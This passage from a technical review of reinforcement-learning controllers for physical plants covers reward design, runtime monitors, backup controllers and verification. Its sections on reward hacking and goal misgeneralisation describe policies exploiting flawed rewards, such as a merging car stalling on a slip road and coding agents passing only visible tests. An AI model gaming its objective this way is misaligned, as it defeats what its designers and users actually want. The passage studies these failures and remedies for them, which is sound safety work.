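| Yokkaichi column | Steady level, pure product, little steam | A trade-off between level and steam, limits on commands |
| Lockheed's air-combat agent | Win the fight | Four rewards, one for each policy |

A short reward can leave much of the specification to other parts of the system. At the cooling plants, the reward covered only energy, and the constraints covered nearly everything else the facility managers cared about. The tearing reward on DIII-D was also short, but it relied on a predictor trained on past discharges.

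Most of the additions required the expertise of plasma physicists, cooling engineers or a former pilot. People added much of this knowledge to the specification only after seeing a policy do something wrong, such as overheating a racing drone's motors. The phrase "high-level goal" fairly describes what these people wanted, but most of what they had to write was more detailed than that.

### Reward hacking

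Reward hacking means getting a high score on the written reward in a way its designers did not want. A reward for lowering a data centre's PUE, its total energy divided by its computers' energy, would encourage this. Suppose the computers draw 1,000 kW and everything else draws 200 kW, so PUE is 1.20. A controller then lets the air get warmer. Cooling power falls by 30 kW, but the fans inside the computers speed up and draw 40 kW more, which counts as computer energy. PUE improves to 1,210 ÷ 1,040, or about 1.16, although the building uses 10 kW more.

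Whether a result counts as reward hacking depends on what the people who wrote the objective wanted, and they may not have decided. This is why the low-elongation plasma on TCV and the head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight are hard to classify.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition that people can test. It starts from a base policy, such as the controller already in use. A written reward is a reasonable proxy, or stand-in, for the true one if the two are positively correlated in the situations that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did:

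$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

where $R$ is the true reward and $J$ is the average a policy earns over time. The definition excludes rewards that were never sensible in the first place, and it gives a clear threshold. By this standard, a policy that saves less energy than its designers hoped isn't hacking as long as it does no worse than the old rules.

### A correct reward, learned wrongly

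A policy can also fail when the reward is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) is named for one such failure, in which a policy competently pursues a goal that earned good scores in training but leads to bad results in new situations.

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which used a video game called CoinRun. The agent earned a reward for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent could earn the reward either by seeking the coin or by going right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided the obstacles, so it hadn't lost its skill.

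Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation need different repairs. To fix reward hacking, someone has to correct the reward, whereas goal misgeneralisation can be addressed with the same reward but needs training situations in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can occur in the same system.

Varying the simulator at random, the usual remedy for the sim-to-real gap, helps only if it produces situations where pursuing the wrong goal loses reward, and produces them often enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested this in three simple maze games. In one, a simulated mouse earned a reward for reaching cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. With ordinary random training, the mouse still headed for the corner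 unless the cheese was somewhere else in at least about 10% of the training mazes. The threshold was also about 10% in a second game, and about 1% in the third.

The researchers then had the training program look for mazes with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible score and the score the policy actually gets. Regret is high when the mouse runs to an empty corner, so those mazes come up more often and the policy has to learn to go to the cheese instead of the corner. This worked even when only 1% of the original mazes had the cheese away from the corner. It worked less well in a more complicated game with keys and chests, where the program's estimates of the best possible score were inaccurate.

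The method also assumes that designers can simulate the revealing situations and that the reward is correct in them. For a plant, people often know least about those situations. Among the cases here, Lockheed's air-combat agent is probably the closest to goal misgeneralisation, since its habit of breaking off attacks suited the extra health it had in training. But its designers had also written substitute rewards, so wrong learning isn't the whole explanation.

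### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

An early systematic study of reward hacking in control tasks came from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulators: motorway traffic with a few automated cars, a COVID-19 epidemic in which the policy set the restrictions, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and an Atari game. They wrote down a true reward for each task, then trained policies on flawed versions, nine in all. The flaws were of three kinds:

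- Wrong weights: the reward contained the right quantities but, for example, penalised acceleration too little.
- Wrong quantity: the reward measured something related to the goal, such as average speed instead of travel time.
- Wrong scope: the reward covered only part of the system, such as the speed of cars near a junction.

For each flawed reward, Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest. Larger networks generally scored higher on the flawed reward, but in five of the nine cases they scored lower on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain size because the policy had switched to a different kind of behaviour.

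In one example, an automated car had to join a motorway, and the reward was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the others slightly, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 cars slow from 30 to 28 metres per second to let the car in, and it also drives at 28. The average is then 28. If the car stays on the slip road and the others keep going at 30, the average is 600 ÷ 21, or about 28.6, so stopping earns a higher reward even though the person in the car never reaches their destination.

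A designer who had tested only small networks would have had no warning. Pan and colleagues also found that longer training, finer control of the accelerator and better information about infections could each lower the true reward, though they tested each in only one simulator. In most tasks the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated, even for the trained policies, so a good correlation in past records is weak evidence that a reward is safe to maximise.

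They then tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by measuring how much a policy's actions differed from those of a smaller, trusted one. Each detector they report scored under 60% on at least one task, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, and one of the researchers decided which ones counted as bad.

In the insulin task, the same policy could count as a success or a failure depending on which reward is treated as the true one. Pan and colleagues trained the policy to reduce health risk, and took the true goal to be low total cost for a patient who is short of money. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, avoiding one visit is worth up to about 4,200 extra units of insulin, but the larger networks used so much that the total cost rose. Laidlaw and colleagues later used a version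 of the task in which health was the true goal and the flawed reward put too much weight on the price of insulin. Many patients would prefer the second goal.

### What later experiments confirmed and revised

Laidlaw and colleagues repeated the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks, with five training runs for each method. The table gives the median true reward, where closer to zero is better. The base policy for traffic imitated human drivers.

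| Policy | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2,280 | −12.3 | −72,600 |
| Trained on the flawed reward | −57,380 | −29.6 | −599,000 |
| Same, with a penalty for straying from the base policy | −1,150 | −11.2 | −47,600 |
| Trained on the true reward | −930 | −2.7 | −43,400 |

Training on the flawed reward gave much worse results than leaving the base policy alone, which confirms that these rewards are hackable. But Laidlaw and colleagues didn't vary network size, so we can't tell from their results whether the sudden changes of 2022 would occur again.

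Other work suggests that stronger optimisation often does harm, but far from always. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated thousands of small artificial problems with randomly chosen true and flawed rewards. In 19.3% of their experiments, optimising the flawed reward more strongly eventually lowered the true one. Designers don't choose rewards at random, so that figure can't be applied to a real plant.

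Greater capability can help a language model find loopholes, but it can also help the model do the job properly. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found visible hacking in one test environment only above a certain model size, much like the thresholds of 2022. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents 30 programming tasks. The agents passed nearly all the tests they could see but failed many hidden ones that combined the same features, though this gap was smaller for stronger models.

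The third row of the table shows a possible remedy. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the policy to maximise

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}$$

where $\tilde R$ is the flawed reward, $\mu$ is the share of time that a policy spends in each situation taking each action, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The $\chi^2$ term grows quickly when a policy spends time in situations that were rare before. Suppose that human drivers are stationary on the slip road 1% of the time. A policy that raises this to 2% has a $\chi^2$ of about 0.01, and one that raises it to 50% has a $\chi^2$ of about 24.

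Comparing the situations a policy reaches with those the base policy reaches worked better than comparing their commands alone. In the insulin task, a policy can give slightly less insulin than usual at every step without any single dose looking unusual, while the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on unusual commands left the patient no better off than the base policy did.

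A strong penalty for leaving familiar conditions would have blocked the savings at plants like the Trane sites, along with any reward hacking, because those savings came from settings that the old rules never used. Laidlaw and colleagues also report results for the best penalty strength, which is easier to find in a simulator where the true reward is known.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) go further and train the policy against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. They report better worst-case results than the earlier method, but someone still has to assume how strong the correlation is.

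A theorem by Skalse and colleagues, restated in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), gives a reason not to expect a complete fix for reward hacking. When the set of possible policies is broad enough, the only useful proxy that can't be hacked is one that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. If designers choose from a finite list of policies, such as a few tested tunings, other unhackable proxies exist.

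### When a penalty is only a price

Designers often turn a limit into a penalty in the reward, and a policy can then earn more by breaking the limit than by keeping to it. Suppose a plant saves 30 units of money an hour by running above a temperature limit, and the reward deducts 20 for each hour it does so. Perfect training would produce a policy that breaks the limit all day, because it gains 10 an hour. Raising the penalty to 40 solves the problem until energy prices change and the saving rises to 50. A penalty of a million would exceed the saving at any energy price, but it could make the policy stay so far from the limit that it wastes energy.

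Constrained RL keeps the reward and the limit apart. In its usual form, training looks for

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

where $c$ measures the violation at each step, such as minutes above the limit, and $d$ is the amount that people will tolerate. A common way to solve this is to give violations a price $\lambda$ and let the program adjust it. Writing $J_r$ and $J_c$ for the two expected sums, the program solves

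$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \bigl[J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\bigr]$$

In the example, the program might start with a penalty of 20. The policy breaks the limit more than $d$ allows, so the program raises the penalty. Once the penalty passes 30, a violation loses more reward than it gains. The designer has to specify how much violation is acceptable but doesn't have to guess what a violation is worth to the plant.

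The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many runs, so a policy can satisfy the constraint even if one run is disastrous. Suppose the limit is one minute above the maximum temperature, ignoring the discount factor. If 99 runs have no violation and one run spends 100 minutes too hot, the average is exactly one minute and the policy satisfies the constraint. So does a policy that is too hot for one minute in every run, which might do no harm, whereas the 100-minute run could wreck a reactor.

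Designers can choose a stricter measure, such as a limit on the average of the worst 5% of runs. In this example that average is 20 minutes, so the first policy would fail. A rule allowing at most 1% of runs to break the limit would still allow the first policy, since one run in 100 is exactly 1%. Designers also need to account for the discount factor, because it makes a violation late in a run count for less than an early one.

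Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained RL only moves the difficulty from writing a reward to writing constraints and their weights. That seems too harsh for a plant where people already know the limits, because an engineer can usually say how hot a pipe may get more easily than how many kilowatt-hours an extra degree is worth. The objection is stronger when the limits are hard to list, as the cooling-plant managers found, because a limit nobody wrote down is missing whether the objective is written as a reward or as constraints.

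### Other ways to write an objective

Several research groups have tried to make objectives easier to write or check. One approach uses temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, such as "reach the target and then stay there". *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks* (Zhao and Campos, 2021) describes a near-English version built at Microsoft, whose five verbs are reach, drive, avoid, minimise and maximise. "Reach" means getting into a target range, while "drive" means getting there and staying. A program translates each statement into logic and calculates a reward from how far the plant is from meeting it.

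When two goals must both be met, the basic rule sets the reward to the smaller of their two margins. If power should stay below 500 kW and water below 45 °F, then at 470 kW and 44.8 °F the margins are 30 and 0.2, so the reward is 0.2. Cutting power by another 20 kW would not change it. To make the margins comparable, someone has to rescale them by deciding how many kilowatts should count as much as one degree. Zhao and Campos recognise that the least satisfied goal can mask the others, and suggest replacing the rule in later versions.

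The generated rewards reportedly trained policies to meet the stated goals, but any goal that nobody stated would still be missing. For a plant, the strongest advantage of writing goals in plain language may be that an operator could read "avoid water above 45 °F" and object to it, which is much harder with a page of reward code.

Control engineers also express objectives as a frequency response, which describes how strongly a controller reacts to slow and fast disturbances. At LIGO, a US observatory that detects gravitational waves, controllers keep the mirrors steady, but their corrections also shake the mirrors slightly and can hide faint signals. The Deep Loop Shaping method builds the desired frequency response into the reward, which favors holding the mirrors firmly against slow movements while adding as little noise as possible in the frequency band where the signals lie.

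Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, tested Deep Loop Shaping on the real instrument in Livingston, Louisiana. The policy cut the noise added by the controller by more than 30 times between 10 and 30 hertz, and by up to 100 times in parts of that band. These figures don't cover the detector's other sources of noise. The result is strong evidence that experts can state a good objective when their field already has a precise way to describe one, but most controlled systems don't have such a clear division between useful and harmful frequencies.

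Language models can write reward code. For *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the code for each of 29 simulated robot tasks and had it propose reward functions, then revise them after seeing the training results. GPT-4's reward functions did better than ones written by human experts on 83% of the tasks. But the researchers judged each attempt with a separate measure of success that people had written, such as how fast the robot ran. Eureka therefore reduced the trial and error of designing a reward, but people still had to define success.

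Another option is to learn the reward from human judgements. People compare examples of behaviour, a network learns to predict their choices, and RL maximises the network's score. This suits experts who, like the facility managers, find it easier to judge cases than to list rules. The learned score is still a proxy for what people want. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier Pong agent that learned from such judgements to keep hitting the ball back and forth instead of winning the point.

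Laidlaw and colleagues measured the effect for a language model, using a large learned reward as the truth and a smaller one as the proxy. Training on the proxy alone lowered the true score from 16.4 to 9.2, and adding the penalty for straying raised it to 16.9. A plant would pose a further problem. People can judge only the recordings they see, so the learned reward would not reflect a rare fault that appears in none of them.

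### Can non-experts write rewards?

If operators set objectives themselves, it matters which form they find easiest. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared two forms in an online study. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the desk". A reward was a table of points for taking certain actions while certain facts were true.

Fifteen people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car, and wrote a goal and a reward to produce each behaviour. Another 15 saw finished goals and rewards and picked the video that matched. Most of the 30 had never taken an AI course. Many people made the same kind of mistake with goals, so the researchers then ran two smaller or simpler versions of the writing task.

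| Task | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, main study (15 people) | 18% | 47% |
| Writing, with videos showing which facts became false (5 people) | 73% | 67% |
| Writing, simpler points table, suitcase task only (15 people) | 67% | 67% |
| Predicting behaviour (15 people) | 93% | 91% |

The most common mistake was to include in the goal a fact that was true only partway through the task. If a robot picks up a suitcase and puts it down, "holding the suitcase" can't be part of the final goal. With clearer videos, goals scored nearly as well as rewards, so the low score for goals in the main study was due more to how the task was presented than to goals themselves.

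People still strongly preferred goals to rewards. In the main study, 87% found goals easier to specify, and writing a reward took about 80% longer and felt like more work. People also tended to write more than necessary, whereas most of Pan's flawed rewards specified too little or the wrong thing.

Rani and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the results provide little evidence about plants. Each task had six or seven facts, four or five actions and no chance events. Participants also had a video of the exact behaviour they were supposed to produce. Nobody had such a video for the Yokkaichi column in the rain, where the hard part was deciding how much steam a steadier level was worth. Still, the study suggests that ordinary users can understand a simple points table, so an operator could probably review one if the designers presented it well.

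### Hand-written controllers have objectives too

Defenders of RL can reply that the old controllers didn't optimise the right thing either. The fixed rules at the Trane sites kept the tower's water temperature constant, though that wasn't the goal in itself. In drone racing, the conventional controller minimised the drone's distance from a planned route, when the aim was to finish quickly. In both cases, the learned system did better on real equipment by a measure that people cared about.

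The reply holds when someone has compared the two controllers by results such as energy used or races finished, rather than by the reward. It is weaker for a new policy that has scored well only in simulation. A PID loop with three adjustable numbers has little room to exploit a flaw in its objective, and after a few years its operators know where it goes wrong. A large network like TCV's is far more able to find behavior that scores well but that nobody has considered.

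MPC differs less from reinforcement learning, because it also searches for the commands that score best on a written formula. Given the same saving of 30 and penalty of 20, it would break the limit too. But an engineer could correct the penalty and rerun the controller that afternoon, whereas a learned policy would usually need retraining and another round of tests.

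## Limits, monitors and backup controllers

Even a policy trained on a good objective can send a harmful command in conditions its training didn't cover. Engineers therefore often put simpler software between the policy and the plant. This software may limit extreme commands, use a model of the plant to block commands that would cause harm, or switch to a backup controller. The stronger protections depend on more assumptions about the plant.

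### Clipping commands to fixed limits

Clipping, or clamping, replaces a command outside a fixed range with the nearest permitted value. For a range from −1 to 1, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, write it as

$$\sigma(u) = \max(-1, \min(1, u))$$

so a command of 1.7 becomes 1. PACMAN's limits on DIII-D work this way. Clipping requires no model of the plant, but it also ignores what the plant is doing. Full throttle is within a car's permitted range on an open road, and also 10 metres from a wall.

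In some systems, limiting the actuator also limits how the system can move. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes an RL policy that turned a small satellite, InnoCube, in orbit by changing the speed of three internal wheels. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other, so capping the wheel speed caps the rotation. The team set caps of 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm) on two axes and 700 rpm on the third. Based on the published figures, the satellite could reach about 12 degrees a second around the first two axes and 24 around the third if it started from rest. Rotation above 20 degrees a second could strain the antennas, so the team also added a monitor that switches the controller off at that rate.

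### Filtering commands through a model

A shield uses a model of the plant to work out which actions are safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proposes placing the shield either before the policy, where it lists the safe actions the policy can choose from, or after the policy, where it replaces only the unsafe actions the policy chooses.

Suppose a tank overflows above 100 litres, an open valve adds up to 2 litres a minute, and the valve must stay open for at least three minutes once it opens. Up to 6 litres can then enter the tank before the valve can be closed, so the shield has to forbid opening it at any level above 94 litres.

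*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the procedure for simple grid games. A program generates the model from the game's code and computes the shield once, before training. For a real plant, engineers have to write an approximate model themselves and leave a margin for its errors.

Control barrier functions do a similar job for quantities that change continuously. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ that is zero or more in every state from which the plant can still be safe. The filter then permits only commands that satisfy

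$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the limit, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. At the limit, $h$ is zero and may not fall at all. Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's.

Suppose a car is approaching a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and its brakes can slow it at 8 m/s², so it needs 25 metres to stop. Let $h$ be the distance to the wall minus this stopping distance, and let $\alpha$ be 1 per second. The policy commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². Each row of the table assumes the car is still travelling at 20 metres per second.

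| Distance to the wall | $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 m | 30 m | 4 m/s² | The policy's command passes unchanged |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 | The car holds its speed |
| 35 m | 10 m | −4 m/s² | The car brakes at half strength |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² | The car brakes fully |

If $h$ were only the distance to the wall, the filter would treat some unsafe states as safe. Hobbs and Mote's tutorial gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed yet, though no command can prevent the crash. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) covers the theory for plants with limited actuators and its uses in cars and walking robots.

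Filters of this kind can work well with learned policies. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026), a policy had to turn a simulated spacecraft without pointing it into a forbidden zone. A barrier filter eliminated the violations and left the average accuracy unchanged at 0.08 degrees. Some runs still never settled on the target, which the paper attributes to the policy. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reports that a filter handling several constraints at once also worked on physical vehicles in a laboratory, with noisy position readings.

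*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a filter's corrections can also push a robot into situations that were rare in training, where the policy may perform badly. The paper addresses this by training the policy on demonstrations that complete the task by different routes. *CBF-RL* (2025) instead keeps the filter on during training, so that the policy learns to respect the limits. A humanoid robot trained this way climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a filter at run time. Leaving the filter out saves computation, but nothing enforces the limits if the policy makes a mistake.

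### How a switch to backup works

Run-time assurance in its Simplex form combines a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple backup, and a monitor that switches between them. The high-performance controller can be a person. On F-16 fighters, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) monitors the pilot's flying, and its backup rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

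For the car, the same design would use full braking as the backup. Suppose the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond, and the car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s².

1. The monitor reads the car's speed, 20 metres per second, and its distance to the wall.
2. It calculates the worst that could happen in the next 0.3 seconds. With full acceleration, the car would travel 6.1 metres and reach 20.9 metres per second.
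3. It adds the stopping distance from that speed, 27.3 metres, which makes 33.4 metres in total.
4. If the wall is further away than that, the policy keeps control. If not, the monitor disconnects the policy and the backup brakes.
5. The backup stays in control until the car is well inside the safe region, so that control doesn't switch rapidly back and forth.

A designer who forgot the delays would set the switch at 25 metres. In the worst case, the car would hit the wall at about 42 km/h, even with the backup braking as hard as it could. Switching at 100 metres would be safe, but the backup would brake on many approaches that the policy could have handled. The car would spend much of its time under the cruder controller, and there would be less reason to train a policy.

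A policy may operate only as close to the limit as engineers can prove the backup can recover from. If they can certify only half of the states from which the backup can recover, the policy can use only that half. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to enlarge the certified region by switching between several backups. Their design kept a path-following robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and their tests included physical hardware.

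Switching too early can also reduce protection. One pilot told the researchers behind Auto GCAS that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery wouldn't be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

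### Two switches on real hardware

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested a switch on a motor-driven arm that balances a pendulum upright. The high-performance controller was a small neural network, which they trained in simulation with an evolutionary algorithm. The backup was a standard linear controller. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculated

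$$s = x^{\mathsf T} P x$$

where $x$ contains the two angles and their rates of change, and the matrix $P$ comes from a model of the pendulum under the backup. If $s$ is below 1, the backup should be able to bring the pendulum upright. The monitor switched to the backup when $s$ reached 1 and returned control to the network only when $s$ fell below 0.1. When the researchers disturbed the pendulum strongly enough, the network began to lose control of it. The backup steadied it, and the network took over again.

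The control program ran every 4 milliseconds. The network's slowest response in 10,000 samples took 3.98 milliseconds, leaving only 0.02 milliseconds to spare. The monitor could also detect late commands.

Unlike the car's monitor, the pendulum's monitor checked only the current state, not the state the next command would produce. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a bad command could in principle put the pendulum beyond recovery in one step. They left out this prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and they say the problem never occurred in their experiments.

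*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes a less planned test on the International Space Station on 27 May 2025. An RL policy moved Astrobee, a cube-shaped flying robot about 30 cm wide, through eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. During the first docking attempt, the position error exceeded its threshold, and the software automatically switched to the robot's standard controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded.

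This is better evidence than a staged fault, but the switch happened only once. The cause is also uncertain, though Chapin and colleagues suspect that the robot misjudged its own position. The standard controller relies on position estimates too, so it might also have moved the robot if the estimate had stayed wrong. The policy was also less accurate than the standard controller in the simulated undocking, so the experiment supports the handover more than it supports the policy.

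### What the protections take for granted

Both filters and backups rely on a model. On a wet road, the car's brakes might slow it by only 4 m/s². Stopping from 20.9 m/s would then take 54.6 metres, so a monitor that switched at 33.4 metres would act too late. The designer can assume wet-road braking all year, but then the monitor will intervene too early on dry days.

A backup must also work from the state in which it takes over. The InnoCube satellite could stop commanding its wheels, because its solar panels produce enough power even while it tumbles, but a racing drone that stopped commanding its motors would fall. In a fusion reactor, the backup would have to take over before the plasma's magnetic field tears. A backup that protects one limit can also break another, as when an aircraft avoids the ground by climbing into forbidden airspace.

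Finally, the monitor depends on its sensors. One of InnoCube's wheel-speed readings jumped by about 185 rpm, although the satellite's movement showed that the wheel hadn't changed speed. Near the cap, a jump like that could trigger a false shutdown, and a reading stuck too low could hide a real violation. A failed navigation sensor could make Auto GCAS roll an F-16 upside down and pull it towards the ground. Auto GCAS therefore doesn't act when a system it depends on has failed, which leaves the pilot without its protection.

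### Which protections the six cases had

The table covers protections in place while the learned controller was running. A dash means the published accounts describe none, although the machine may have had safeguards of its own.

| Case | Limits on commands | Check of predicted effects | What could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCV tokamak | – | – | – |
| Tearing control on DIII-D, with PACMAN | Fixed ranges | Predicted risk guides the controller | No trusted backup yet |
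| Racing drones | – | – | – |
| Trane cooling plants | 59 constraints | Ten networks predict sensor readings | The old rules, automatically |
| Yokkaichi column | Rule-based limits and interlocks | – | Operators, or emergency shutdown |
| X-62A fighter | Minimum distances in the test plan | – | Safety pilots on board |

The cooling plants had the most complete protection, although their failures were probably among the least dangerous. They were also the easiest to protect, because their software had five minutes for each decision and the old rules could run the building from almost any state. A fast machine needs automatic protection more, but it leaves less time for the monitor to calculate and for the backup controller to regain control.

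### What a run of successes proves

Suppose that a controller fails in a fraction $p$ of independent trials. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. A failure rate that would give such a run less than a 5% chance is hard to believe after the run has happened, so the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still plausible |
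|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten flights or plasma shots without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a controller that fails about one time in four. For more than a few trials, all without failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials if none fail and about 4,700 if one does.

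For a plant that runs continuously, engineers can count hours instead. The Yokkaichi column's 840 hours without a manual takeover are compatible with a rate as high as one takeover every 280 hours. Its four years in service are much stronger evidence, if nobody overlooked a problem. Commercial aviation has a far stricter standard, under which a catastrophic failure counts as extremely improbable only if it happens about once per billion flight hours or less. Demonstrating that through flight testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying nonstop.

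Real trials are seldom independent. Ten shots on the same day share the same sensors and vessel wall condition, and 3,000 summer days include no frost. Retraining also produces a new controller, so strictly speaking, the count of trials restarts each time. The Trane plants retrained their networks every day.

A backup controller can reduce the number of trials needed to show that a system rarely fails. If 300 successes limit the policy's failure rate to about 1%, and 300 successful recoveries do the same for the backup, multiplying the two rates suggests that both should fail together only about once in 10,000 trials. Showing that directly would take 30,000 trials. But multiplying the rates is valid only if the two fail for unrelated reasons, and a single bad position estimate can make both fail.

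### Where simulation and formal proof stop

A simulator can run 3,000 trials overnight and search for the conditions that make a policy fail, but the resulting failure rate applies only to the simulated plant. In a simulation of seven manoeuvres, InnoCube's policy settled on its target in 14 to 38 seconds. In orbit it took 44 to 96 seconds, and in some tests the wheels didn't respond for up to 20 seconds after being switched on. The final pointing error stayed within the 1-degree target both in simulation and in orbit, but the simulator hadn't predicted the delay.

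Engineers can narrow the gap by replacing simulated parts with real ones in stages. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, start with simulation, then run the policy on the flight processor, and then add real sensors and wheels. Next, robots in a laboratory can imitate the spacecraft's motion before the policy flies in orbit. At each stage, the policy's commands must affect what it observes next. Recorded data can't meet this requirement, because it stays the same whatever the policy does. The team's hardware tests had not yet included faulty sensors or actuators, which a backup most needs to handle.

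Formal verification can check every state in a range instead of a sample. For the car, a program might start with all speeds from 19 to 21 metres per second and all distances from 60 to 65 metres. It calculates a region that certainly contains every state the car could reach one step later, then repeats the calculation from that region. If none of the regions touches the wall, the policy is safe from every starting state for the number of steps calculated, provided the model is right.

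These regions usually have to be larger than the true set of states, and the excess can build up. If each step widens the region by an extra 5%, it will be about 130 times too wide after 100 steps. It may then touch the wall even if the policy is safe. At TCV's rate of 10,000 commands a second, 100 steps take a hundredth of a second.

Checking a neural network by itself is easier than checking it together with the response of the system it controls. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) calls the first open-loop verification. An example is proving that small amounts of noise don't change how a network classifies an image. A controller needs the second, closed-loop verification. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, report progress but still call scalability the central obstacle. Methods that split the problem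 into many cases can't handle large networks, and methods that pass bounds through the network lose too much precision.

*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit for such methods at hundreds of neurons. Statistical methods can handle larger networks but give weaker guarantees. Even for a small network, a proof holds only under its assumptions about the hardware. InnoCube's policy had just 192 neurons in its hidden layers, but a proof based on the assumption that the wheels respond immediately wouldn't have covered wheels that did nothing for 20 seconds.

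In the motion-planning paper, a large network proposes a path and a small controller keeps the robot close to it, so engineers can verify the controller instead of the network. Simplex similarly lets engineers verify the monitor and backup once, then retrain the policy without repeating the proof, as long as the plant hasn't changed.

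## What human operators can still see and decide

An automatic monitor acts only on the limits engineers have built into it, so people have to notice everything else. In the six cases, only some people moved from doing routine work to setting goals for the software that took it over, a change that accounts of learned controllers often present as a move up for operators. There is little evidence of how well these people could oversee work they no longer did themselves.

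### Why people gave up the decisions

TCV's network acted faster than any person could, and BCOOLER compared far more combinations of settings in five minutes than a person could. Google's operators could keep up with their system's recommendations but found them too much work to carry out.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made a system perform worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

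The table compares the time between commands with the 0.22 seconds that expert drone pilots need on average to react to what they see. The last column is approximate, and its last two entries are guesses based on how slowly those plants change.

| Learned controller | Time between commands | Commands in 0.22 s | Time before a mistake does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCV plasma control | 0.1 ms | 2,200 | Milliseconds |
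| Delft racing drone | 2 ms | 110 | A fraction of a second |
| PACMAN on DIII-D | About 20 ms | 11 | About half a second after tearing |
| Heron's air-combat agent | About 100 ms | 2 | About a second when flying head-on |
| Trane cooling plants | 5 minutes | Under 0.001 | Minutes or longer |
| Yokkaichi column | Not published (operators took 15 minutes) | – | Minutes or longer |

Only in the last two rows can a person reliably correct the controller while it runs. Even there, reacting is the quickest part of the job. A person can step in usefully only if

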